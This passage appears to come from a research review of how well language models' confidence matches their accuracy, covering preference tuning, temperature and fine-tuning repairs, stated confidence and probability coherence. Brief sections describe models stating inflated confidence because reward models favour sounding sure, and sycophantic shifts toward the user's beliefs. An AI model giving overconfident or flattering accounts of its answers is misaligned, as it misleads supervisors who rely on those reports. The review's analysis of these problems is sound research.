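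The pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts human writing, so the model's confidence may reflect what people say rather than what is true. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot separate the two. Where many people repeat the same mistake, a model can predict text well and still be confidently wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA for a related reason: its questions are not typical of the training text. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on it, but their models could see the correct answer among the options, which is not possible with open questions.

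Finally, letter probabilities take a single pass through the model, but someone has to supply the options. Confidence about meanings needs no options, but it took 50 samples per question in the tests, often with a second language model to group them. Grouping is also hardest for some of the outputs that people most want to check. On a set of programming problems, Kadavath and colleagues found that the spread of a model's samples became a worse guide to its ability as models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. They measured the spread over exact wordings. Grouping programs by what they do would help, but deciding whether two programs do the same thing can be as hard as checking them. Long prose is also hard to group, because two samples can agree on one claim and contradict each other on the next.

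## What does preference tuning do to calibration, and can it be undone?

In March 2023 OpenAI published two calibration plots of GPT-4, one from before its reinforcement learning and one from after. Both use multiple-choice questions from a subset of MMLU and take the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence. ECE was 0.007 before tuning and 0.074 after. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the plots as evidence that base models are often calibrated and that models may lose this when reinforcement learning replaces the pretraining loss.

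Two plots can't show which part of the later training worsened calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the open model Mistral 7B with a version after supervised fine-tuning and a version after DPO, called Zephyr. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations with the same next-token loss as pretraining, whereas DPO uses a different loss. The base and supervised versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which suggests the change of loss as the cause.

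Tuned models are often less well calibrated than their base models. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) compared Llama and Llama 2 base models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters with their tuned counterparts, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. Averaged over seven tasks, every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model. Solved examples in the prompt made the base models much better calibrated but hardly helped the tuned ones.

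### Why rewards favour certainty

The first cause is that a reward is usually not a proper scoring rule. Suppose that, on everything a model knows, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%. Now suppose that training rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0. If the model chooses A with probability *p*, its expected reward is

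$$0.6p+0.4(1-p)=0.4+0.2p$$

which keeps rising until *p* reaches 1. The best policy is to answer A every time, with a token probability of 100% and an accuracy of 60%.

RLHF usually also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which stops the probabilities from going all the way to 1. If *r* is the reward and *β* the weight of the penalty, the best tuned model is

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y)\propto p_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

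If *β* is 0.1 and the expected rewards of A and B are 0.6 and 0.4, the odds of A over B grow by a factor of 7.4, and A's probability rises from 60% to 92%. *Know When You're Wrong* describes how each training update shifts probability toward answers with even a slight advantage, until, over many updates, the probability of those answers approaches 100%.

DPO uses a log loss, as pretraining does, but it scores forecasts of which of two answers people prefer, not which answer is right. The loss also depends only on how far the odds between the two answers have moved from the starting model. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when A's odds against B have grown by a factor of 1.5 to the power 1/*β*. With *β* at 0.1, a common setting, that is a factor of 58, which takes A from an even chance to 98%. Annotators often label each pair only once, so a narrow preference looks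 the same in the data as a strong one, and the loss keeps falling as the odds of the preferred answer grow. The *Zephyr* paper (2023) reports that its model overfit strongly after one pass of DPO through the data, with perfect accuracy on the training pairs.

### From preferred answers to preferred letters

Preference data mostly consist of whole responses that differ in style, tone and helpfulness, so it isn't obvious why training on them should affect the choice between "A" and "B" in an exam. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute the effect on exam answers to preference collapse, in which a model favours one response more strongly than people do, like the model above that turns a 60% preference into 98%. They argue that this exaggerated preference carries over to pairs the model has never seen, including answer letters,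 so it puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is correct. They present calibration plots that fit this explanation, but they didn't isolate the carry-over from other effects of tuning.

He and colleagues ran a more controlled test of a similar idea. They split the probability of an answer into two parts:

$$P(\text{answer})=P(\text{answer}\mid\text{format})\times P(\text{format})$$

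On a multiple-choice question, a base model might start its response with an answer letter only 40% of the time, and otherwise begin with something like "Let's think". If it chooses B in 70% of the cases where it does give a letter, B's total probability is 28%. Ideally, tuning would raise the 40% to nearly 100% and leave the 70% unchanged. He et al. found that both supervised fine-tuning and preference learning changed both percentages together, and that each stage raised the model's confidence whatever happened to its accuracy.

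He et al. then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether two questions were duplicates, with answers in the form "(A)". They trained one version only on the opening bracket, which marks the format, another only on the letter, and a third on both. On MMLU, the bracket-only version had about the same accuracy and ECE as the base model given solved examples in its prompt, while the other two were overconfident. A model can therefore learn to answer in the desired form without losing calibration. He et al. call this a proof of concept, because nobody knows how to separate format from answer in open-ended text. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference tuning, so it supports the spillover explanation for preference tuning only indirectly.

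### Rewards for sounding sure

A third cause affects the confidence that models state. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, to compare two models before and after preference tuning. Llama 3 8B was tuned with RLHF and Tulu 2 7B with DPO. They found that RLHF tends to make models state more confidence in their responses, and traced this to the reward models, which gave higher scores to responses with high stated confidence regardless of their quality.

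Even a small bias of this kind has a large effect over a long training run. If "Confidence: 9 out of 10" scores slightly better than "Confidence: 4 out of 10" whether the answer is right or wrong, the model gets a higher score by writing 9 every time. A proper scoring rule would prevent this by penalising a confident wrong answer more heavily than a hesitant one. The bias can't explain the GPT-4 plots, which use the probabilities of the answer letters, and correcting those probabilities would not remove the bias from the model's stated confidence.

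The chat format adds to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. They also note that RLHF can increase sycophancy, in which a model shifts its confidence toward what the user believes.

Popular benchmarks also reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, so a lab that chooses training methods by benchmark scores will tend to favor guessing.

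### Studies that found no uniform harm

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* that instruction tuning damaged calibration and RLHF did no significant further harm, which is nearly the opposite of what the Zephyr comparison concluded. They trained LLaMA-7B first on instructions and then with RLHF, and measured ECE on next-word prediction, factual text and MMLU.

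Their results also suggest why, since the damage grew with each pass through the instruction data and was worse with Alpaca, a set of similar machine-written examples, than with more varied conversations written by volunteers. The damage was much smaller when they trained only a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model. But they also used LoRA for the RLHF stage, so it may have prevented damage that full training would have caused there. Training length could explain some of the conflict between the two studies. Zhu and colleagues made three passes through their instruction data, whereas the published Zephyr recipe has one supervised pass followed by three of DPO, so Zephyr's supervised stage may have done less damage. But length doesn't explain why RLHF did so little harm, because that stage also lasted three passes and calibration did not worsen during them. The studies also measured confidence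 differently, one by token probabilities and the other by agreement among samples.

Other results vary by model and task. In *Know When You're Wrong*, the tuned GLM-4 9B had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086 on four classification tasks, but between 0.137 and 0.315 when it judged its own answers to maths and trivia questions. Xiao and colleagues found that the official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated and deliberately chose four tuned models that were not, so their figures show how much damage tuning can do rather than how much it usually does.

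*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that fine-tuning did not consistently improve or worsen the calibration of models that answer questions about images, though the fine-tuning was not specifically preference tuning. The ECE of LLaVA-13B rose from 0.101 to 0.139 on one benchmark and fell from 0.207 to 0.096 on another. The model's average confidence rose sharply on both. On the second benchmark, it went from underconfident (37% confidence, 58% accuracy) to overconfident (83% confidence, 74% accuracy), but the gap was smaller. Fine-tuning that raises confidence can therefore improve ECE if the original model was underconfident.

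### What does a tuned model's probability mean?

The GPT-4 plots could also mean that tuning changed what the model's answer probabilities represent, without removing any knowledge. Suppose a model estimates that answer A has an 80% chance of being right and B a 20% chance. A pretrained model, which imitates text, should write A 80% of the time. An assistant that can give only one letter should write A every time, because A is more likely to be right. Its probability of writing A is then 100%, although it still estimates an 80% chance that A is right.

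Some of this change is desirable. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model calibrated in a certain weak sense must make errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. To avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", a model must depart from the probabilities it learned in pretraining.

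Preference tuning might only make a model's probabilities too extreme, or it might destroy information about which answers are doubtful. A monitor who takes the probabilities at face value is misled in both cases. A simple rule that makes the probabilities less extreme should restore calibration in the first case, but no such rule can recover the information lost in the second.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues largely restored the calibration of an RLHF model by dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 on every task. On a question with two options, this lowers a probability of 97% to 80% and one of 99% to 86%. Because the correction adds no information about individual questions, the tuned model must still have given higher probabilities to answers that were more likely to be correct.

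The formula for the best tuned model shows when one temperature should be enough. If the reward for each answer rises in proportion to the logarithm of its starting probability, with a factor *k*, then

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y)\propto p_{\text{start}}(y)^{\,1+k/\beta}$$

and a temperature of 1 + *k*/*β* exactly reverses the change. A reward that also depends on something else, such as style, distorts the probabilities in ways that a single number can't undo.

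He et al. tested the fixed temperature of 2.5 on Llama-2-Chat 70B and found it a strong baseline, but the best temperature differed widely between tasks. For multiple-choice questions, the charitable reading that tuning only rescales the model's probabilities is therefore mostly right, though the amount of rescaling is not the same for every task.

### The base model as a reference

Fitting a separate temperature for each task normally takes labelled examples. He and colleagues found that the usual fitting method was unreliable with only five examples per task, and on OpenBookQA, a science test, it left calibration worse than before. The only method they tried that improved calibration on all seven tasks was choosing the temperature that brought the tuned model's probabilities closest to those of its base model.

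The approach can make the tuned model underconfident on questions where the two models give different answers, because the tuned model may have learned something new that the base model's confidence doesn't reflect. An earlier method, DACA, deals with this by fitting the temperature only on questions where the two models agree. It needs no labels, but it discards all the other questions.

In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared provisional answers read off at every layer of the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On questions where the final answers agreed, the two versions stayed close through all the layers, but the tuned one ended with inflated confidence. Where the final answers differed, the versions diverged sharply at one intermediate layer. The first pattern fits the charitable reading,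 but the second shows that tuning also changes how a model reaches some of its answers.

Their method, Dual-Align, uses both kinds of question. Where the two versions stay close, it mainly matches the tuned model's final probabilities to the base model's. Where they diverge, it gives more weight to matching how steadily each model's support for its answer builds up over the later layers. The result is still a single temperature, so the answers don't change. On multiple-choice questions, it had these effects on ECE:

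| Tuned model | No correction | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |

On Gemma 3 27B, Dual-Align cut ECE from 0.238 to 0.052, while DACA cut it to 0.168. But with enough labels, ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well as Dual-Align on the two models in the table. The base model is therefore mainly useful as a substitute for labels when there are none.

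### Retraining the tuned model

Xiao and colleagues instead changed the model's weights. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning trains a preference-tuned model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. Adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference, so their reported results use ordinary log loss on the correct letter. In effect, the method briefly returns to the kind of loss used before preference tuning.

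On a DPO-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning reduced ECE from 0.195 to 0.024, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.113. This was the widest gap between the two methods among the four models tested. On the other three, temperature scaling brought ECE to between 0.060 and 0.080, and fine-tuning to between 0.038 and 0.065. On ARC-Challenge, a science exam that was not in the training data, temperature scaling was slightly better on two models and clearly worse on the other two. On the familiar questions, temperature scaling was better for all four models by a second measure, which scores the confidence in every option rather than only the chosen one. Fine-tuning, which takes more compute, is therefore better on the usual ECE, but its advantage is less general than the headline figures suggest.

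Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 4 percentage points on the familiar questions after fine-tuning, and it also rose on ARC-Challenge. The fine-tuned models kept most of the gains from preference tuning. When GPT-4 compared their responses with those of the original preference-tuned models, it chose the fine-tuned models' responses 46% to 62% of the time.

Training for higher accuracy did worsen calibration. A variant that also trained on the text of the questions raised the Llama model's accuracy from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090 even with a penalty for calibration error. Without the penalty, accuracy reached about 90% but calibration was poor. With the penalty alone, the model guessed at random, with 25% accuracy and almost no calibration error. Xiao and colleagues conclude that beyond some level of accuracy, perfect calibration is impossible. This limit applies to what the network itself learns.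 Relabeling its confidence afterwards, as in the first section's worked example, can still reduce ECE without changing any answers.

*Know When You're Wrong* applied a similar repair to Qwen3 4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on seven tasks cut average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Temperature scaling could hardly have raised AUROC this much, since it barely changes how answers rank by confidence. Some of the gain probably came from learning the tasks, as average accuracy rose from 78% to 82%. For maths and trivia, the model trained on its own correct solutions. Training on GSM8K's original solutions instead lowered accuracy on that benchmark from 92.5% to 83.1%.

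The same study trained other copies of the model on the same data with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. ECE fell slightly, to 0.117 and 0.135 respectively, because accuracy rose. AUROC was 0.785 with DPO and 0.809 with GRPO, so neither method much changed how well confidence identifies mistakes. Since the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, these runs show that more of it doesn't repair calibration, but they don't measure how much the earlier training harmed it.

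After the repair, an operator could choose how cautious to make a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence is below a set threshold. Before the repair, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because most confidences were close to 0 or 1. Afterwards, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

### Which repairs can users apply?

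| Repair | What it needs | Effect on accuracy | Can a user of a closed model apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature of 2.5 | Probabilities of the answer options | None | Yes, if the provider reveals the probabilities |
| Fitted temperature | The same, plus labelled examples | None | Yes, on the same condition |
| Temperature fitted to the base model (He and colleagues, DACA) | Probabilities from both models and sample questions | None | No, unless the provider also offers the base model |
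| Dual-Align | Both models' internal layers and unlabelled questions | None | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning after preference tuning | The weights and thousands of labelled questions | Small average gains in tests | Only through a provider's fine-tuning service |

The last route is available for some closed models. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to state its confidence more accurately. But the user depends on the provider to offer fine-tuning and has to repeat the work when the model is replaced.

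Correcting the probabilities takes fewer resources and can work well. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) fitted a correction to the confidence of several models, including closed ones. After the correction, GPT-4o's ECE on new questions was at most 0.048 on any benchmark. The average across models was below 0.05 on most benchmarks, but reached 0.074 on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions.

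In the same study, GPT-4o mini gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions before correction, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. A correction based only on that number gives all of a model's 1.0 answers the same new confidence, so a supervisor still can't use it to choose which of them to check. Relabelling can't help the constant forecaster in the first section for the same reason.

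## Can a model say how sure it is, in numbers, in words and about long answers?

Many providers hide a model's token probabilities, but anyone can ask the model how sure it is. Two of the five requests on the 2021 list, for uncertainty in language and for probabilities with contingencies, depend on what the model writes in reply. A third, for confidence in free-form answers, is also hard to meet with token probabilities.

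### Training GPT-3 to state its confidence

In an early demonstration, Lin, Hilton and Evans (*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, 2022) trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, to write a confidence figure after its answer to an arithmetic question. GPT-3's arithmetic ability was very different from a person's, so it couldn't succeed by copying how sure a person would be.

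The training targets came from GPT-3's own accuracy. Lin and colleagues sorted questions, mainly addition and subtraction, into narrow types and tested GPT-3 on 100 questions of each type. If it got 19 right, "19%" became the target for all 100, including the 19. They acknowledge that this is crude, because an easy question can belong to a hard type. After training GPT-3 on about 10,000 examples, they tested it on two new sets of questions. One had questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, and the other had multiplication and division. The table gives the Brier scores.

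| Source of confidence | Several correct answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same number for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best of the four on the first set. On the second, it did no better than a constant and worse than the untrained token probabilities. The trained model was also underconfident on the questions with several answers, which were easier for it. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on those questions and 21% on the training questions.

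Fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as the full training. Lin and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-3 already contained information about its likely mistakes and only had to learn to report it.

Chat models now give a percentage on request, without needing training just to produce one. Training can still improve that number. Researchers have since tried reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule, which Lin and colleagues considered more principled.

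### Asking without training

A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked five tuned models for their confidence without any special training. They reported that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. But most of the providers hid those probabilities, so they estimated them by sampling ten answers and grouping them by meaning. The study therefore compared stated confidence with sampling-based confidence, not with token probabilities. These are the ECE figures for GPT-4 on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions:

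| GPT-4's confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples that agree | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated percentage | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated percentage, after listing four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Words, read as people read them | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Words, read by GPT-4's record | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

Listing four guesses improved calibration a lot on the two harder sets. The idea comes from a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

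In the last two rows, GPT-4 chose from a list of phrases that ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". Tian and colleagues turned the phrases into numbers in two ways, using either a survey of 123 people or GPT-4's accuracy with each phrase on a separate set of questions. On SciQ, switching from the survey numbers to the accuracy-based ones cut ECE from 0.148 to 0.028. GPT-4's phrases did distinguish between levels of accuracy, but those levels differed from the ones people associate with the phrases. A supervisor would need marked answers to work out the right numbers.

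In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results. They asked five models for a percentage confidence on eight sets of questions, covering arithmetic, common sense, law and ethics. The percentages were mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Average ECE ranged from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4, and AUROC from 0.513 to 0.627, so even GPT-4's confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school maths problems, it gave 100% every time, making it a real example of the constant forecaster. Its ECE was only 0.064 because it was right 94% of the time.

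Sampling did better in this study. For GPT-3.5, agreement among five samples had an average AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.564 for a single stated percentage. AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927 on the school maths problems, but only from 0.522 to 0.656 on professional law.

These results seem to contradict those of Tian and colleagues, who found sampling worse. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Arithmetic slips tend to produce scattered wrong answers, so disagreement among samples exposes them. A model that has learned a common misconception repeats it in every sample, and agreement then reflects overconfidence. One study also emphasised calibration, and the other discrimination.

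The results of more recent comparisons still depend on the task and the model. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had eight models score texts for qualities such as formality and politeness, and counted a score as right if it was close enough to the human one. On a subset of the data, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among sampled answers for seven of the eight models. But for the four open models, the token probabilities of the score did much better than either, with an average ECE between 0.180 and 0.228, compared with 0.425 to 0.540 for stated confidence.

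Wang and colleagues also show how trusting the stated figures can distort research. GPT-5 nano classified about 4,000 sentences from minutes of the US central bank's policy committee by whether they favoured tighter or looser policy. The researchers then estimated how strongly the committee's stance moved with inflation. The coefficient was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with GPT-5 nano's. Keeping only the labels with stated confidence above 90 lowered the estimate to 0.026, when it should have brought it closer to the human one. Some of the fall may come from dropping sentences rather than from bad labels, since the human estimate used every sentence.

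### Eleven models on easy and hard questions

The broadest evidence on stated confidence comes from Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They preregistered their analysis plan and listed their later departures from it. They tested 11 models, from Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 to OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answer and were right 79% of the time.

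The nine-point gap hides large differences between the sets. The next table averages the 11 models' results on each.

| Question set | Stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 82% | 94% |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval (predicting age at death) | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval (judging a supplied answer) | 69% | 52% |

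The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. Psychologists have known of this "hard-easy effect" in people since the 1970s. With the six sets weighted equally, average confidence was 80% and average accuracy was 73%, but this gap depends on the mix of easy and hard questions.

The difficulty of a question set also depends on the model. Four models answered at least 95% of the logic puzzles correctly, and the other seven answered no more than 45% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B had a stated confidence of 89% and an accuracy of 34%, while o3 had a stated confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 97%.

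HaluEval is a special case because the models didn't choose the answers they rated. About half were deliberately false, and the prompt presented each one as the model's own earlier answer. Claude Sonnet 4 gave them 96% confidence on average and o3 gave them 54%. Some of the overconfidence may come from that framing, since instruction-tuned models are more confident in answers presented as their own.

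### LifeEval

Question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, which varies difficulty while keeping the kind of question the same. In a typical item, the model must guess how old an American man who has lived to at least 25 will be when he dies. It also states how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

The true probability comes from life tables published by the US Social Security Administration. For each age *i*, the tables give the chance *q_i* that a person who reaches that age dies before the next birthday. If *S_i* is the chance of surviving from the starting age to age *i*, the probability that a guess *g* is within *r* years is

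$$p=\sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} S_i\,q_i$$

Suppose about 60% of 25-year-old men reach 78, and about 5% of those die at that age. Then about 3% of the original group die at 78. If the shares for 77 and 79 are similar, about 9% die at one of these three ages, so a model that guesses a 25-year-old man will die at 78, give or take a year, should state about 9% confidence.

Because each guess has a known probability, a researcher can check a single confidence figure without waiting for an outcome or averaging over many answers.

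With the one-year window, the hardest level, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true figure was 9.6%. With the 20-year window they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. Most of the error was in the confidence, not the guesses. Ten of the 11 models scored between 53% and 55% over the whole test, where the best possible guesses would have succeeded 56.8% of the time.

The five models sold as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. Some of that advantage may come from memory. An automated check found strong signs that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used specific values from the life tables in about 71% of their responses, and that o3 had done so in half of its responses. The hard-easy pattern remained when Michael and colleagues excluded the responses with such signs.

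### How noise alone produces the pattern

Even a perfectly calibrated model can show the hard-easy effect. For example, a model might have a 90% chance of answering each of 100 easy questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of 100 hard ones, but classify a question correctly as easy or hard only 75% of the time.

Of the 100 questions that it takes to be easy, 75 really are easy and 25 are hard, so it gets 67.5 + 12.5 = 80 right on average. Of those that it takes to be hard, it gets 22.5 + 37.5 = 60 right. The calibrated response is to state 80% when a question looks easy and 60% when it looks hard. This is what happens when a researcher then sorts the questions by their real difficulty:

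| | States 80% | States 60% | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy questions | 75 | 25 | 75% | 90% |
| 100 hard questions | 25 | 75 | 65% | 50% |

The model appears 15 points underconfident on easy questions and 15 points overconfident on hard ones, although its ECE is zero. Confidence moves less than accuracy because the model sees difficulty only through a noisy signal. If *m* is the average accuracy and *p* the accuracy at some level of difficulty, average confidence at that level is

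$$m+k(p-m)$$

where *k* is 1 for a model that judges difficulty perfectly and 0 for one that can't judge it at all. In the example *k* is 0.25.

Michael and colleagues accept noise as the main explanation of the pattern but say it doesn't fully explain the overconfidence. Their data support this. In the example, the errors on easy and hard questions cancel out, but the 11 models were overconfident overall. LifeEval questions also state the width of the window, so a model doesn't have to guess how hard each one is, and a model that used this information well would be calibrated at every width. Noise can still explain part of the 34.2%. Confidence can't fall below zero, so errors near the bottom of the scale are mostly upward.

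If the pattern comes only from noise, the stated figures are sound on average, and a supervisor can use them unchanged unless other information shows which questions are hard. When the supervisor has that information, as in LifeEval, the figures need correcting.

### Models from 2026

None of the 11 models is current. Tests of newer ones are smaller, and they show very large differences between models.

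In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions about physical scenes, precise calculations, the exact wording of books, and unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

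Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. This does not by itself prove miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time and always states 50% scores 0.25. A score above 0.25, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367, does prove miscalibration, because always stating 50% gives a score of 0.25 whatever the accuracy.

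*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on 41 questions about financial documents, with three runs per question. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5%, and 82.9% were marked right. Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% in 97 answers, with an average of 94.5%, and 94.8% of those were marked right. It stated between 80% and 89% in 20 other answers, and 65% of those were marked right, so it was less accurate when it stated lower confidence. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers over their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", which makes both models look more overconfident than they were.

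On some tasks, a model's stated confidence is not a useful guide to whether its answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so the stated figure mostly reflected which model had produced it.

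The most extreme overconfidence comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that, by its own estimate, it had at least an even chance of settling, and give a probability for each. The researchers removed 13, mostly because the problem was already solved or badly stated. The model's forecasts for the remaining 87 averaged 61.7%, but it settled nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.093 that a forecast of 10.3% for every problem would have scored.

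Some of this gap comes from how the model chose the problems. If its forecasts contain random errors, a list of problems with high forecasts will include many whose chances it happened to overestimate. The gap might be smaller on problems that a mathematician picked, though selection seems unlikely to explain all of it.

The forecasts were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. This evidence is weak because five of the nine successes came from two groups of closely related problems.

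### Probabilities with contingencies

The contingent forecasts on the 2021 list have to fit with the model's other forecasts. For any events A and B, the law of total probability requires that

$$P(A)=P(A\mid B)\,P(B)+P(A\mid \text{not }B)\,P(\text{not }B)$$

A model that breaks this rule gives different answers depending on how a supervisor divides up the question. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths found that models' judgments broke several simple identities of this type, in patterns similar to those in people's judgments.

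Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law itself. In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Some sources are careful and some careless, and the model has to judge which from their past reports. Let A be the closure of the plant, and B the event that one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. The correct values are 0.258 for P(B), 0.114 for P(A) if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The Gazette reports that the plant will stay open, so closure is less likely if the Gazette is reliable. The law then gives

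$$0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374=0.029+0.278=0.307$$

Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't adjust one to fit another. If a model gave the four correct values on the left but answered 0.40 when asked directly about the closure, its answers would be incoherent by about nine percentage points. The study measures the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). In this example, the gap is 0.41. Near 50%, a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

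Some items came in three wordings, which makes it possible to separate gaps that change with the wording from gaps that persist across wordings. Averaging over several wordings reduces the first kind. The table's figure for persistent gaps gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average gap.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Error against the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
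| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The two most coherent models gave probabilities that were, on average, within about two percentage points of those implied by their own decompositions. All seven models were nearly perfect on the synthetic puzzles that stated every number. The gaps were largest when the evidence was verbal, such as "most sources are careful", and the claim had several parts that all had to be true. On those items the average gap was 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini.

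A model's answers can be coherent without being accurate. For example, answering 50% to every question would satisfy the law perfectly. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error against the true probability was about four times its average gap. An error of 0.34 means stating 58% when the true probability is 50%. Part of this error is unavoidable because nobody can say exactly what number "usually" stands for.

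The check is still useful for monitoring because it works without knowing the correct answers. In every model, larger gaps between the two estimates correlated with larger errors (0.40 to 0.62). Some of that correlation is automatic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The check also doesn't show which estimate is wrong. When the gap was large, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, while the decomposition was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek.

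A contingent forecast can also fail by confusing "if B happens" with "if we make B happen". One item described batteries that technicians had charged slowly or fast. Most of the slowly charged batteries came from an older production line, and these kept their capacity much more often than the slowly charged ones from a newer line. DeepSeek V4-Pro had to estimate how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly regardless of which line it came from. It answered 67%, the success rate among batteries that technicians had in fact charged slowly, but the correct figure was 60.5%. The seven models made this kind of mistake in only two of 70 checks, but it matters because a supervisor deciding whether to intervene needs a forecast of what would happen if they did.

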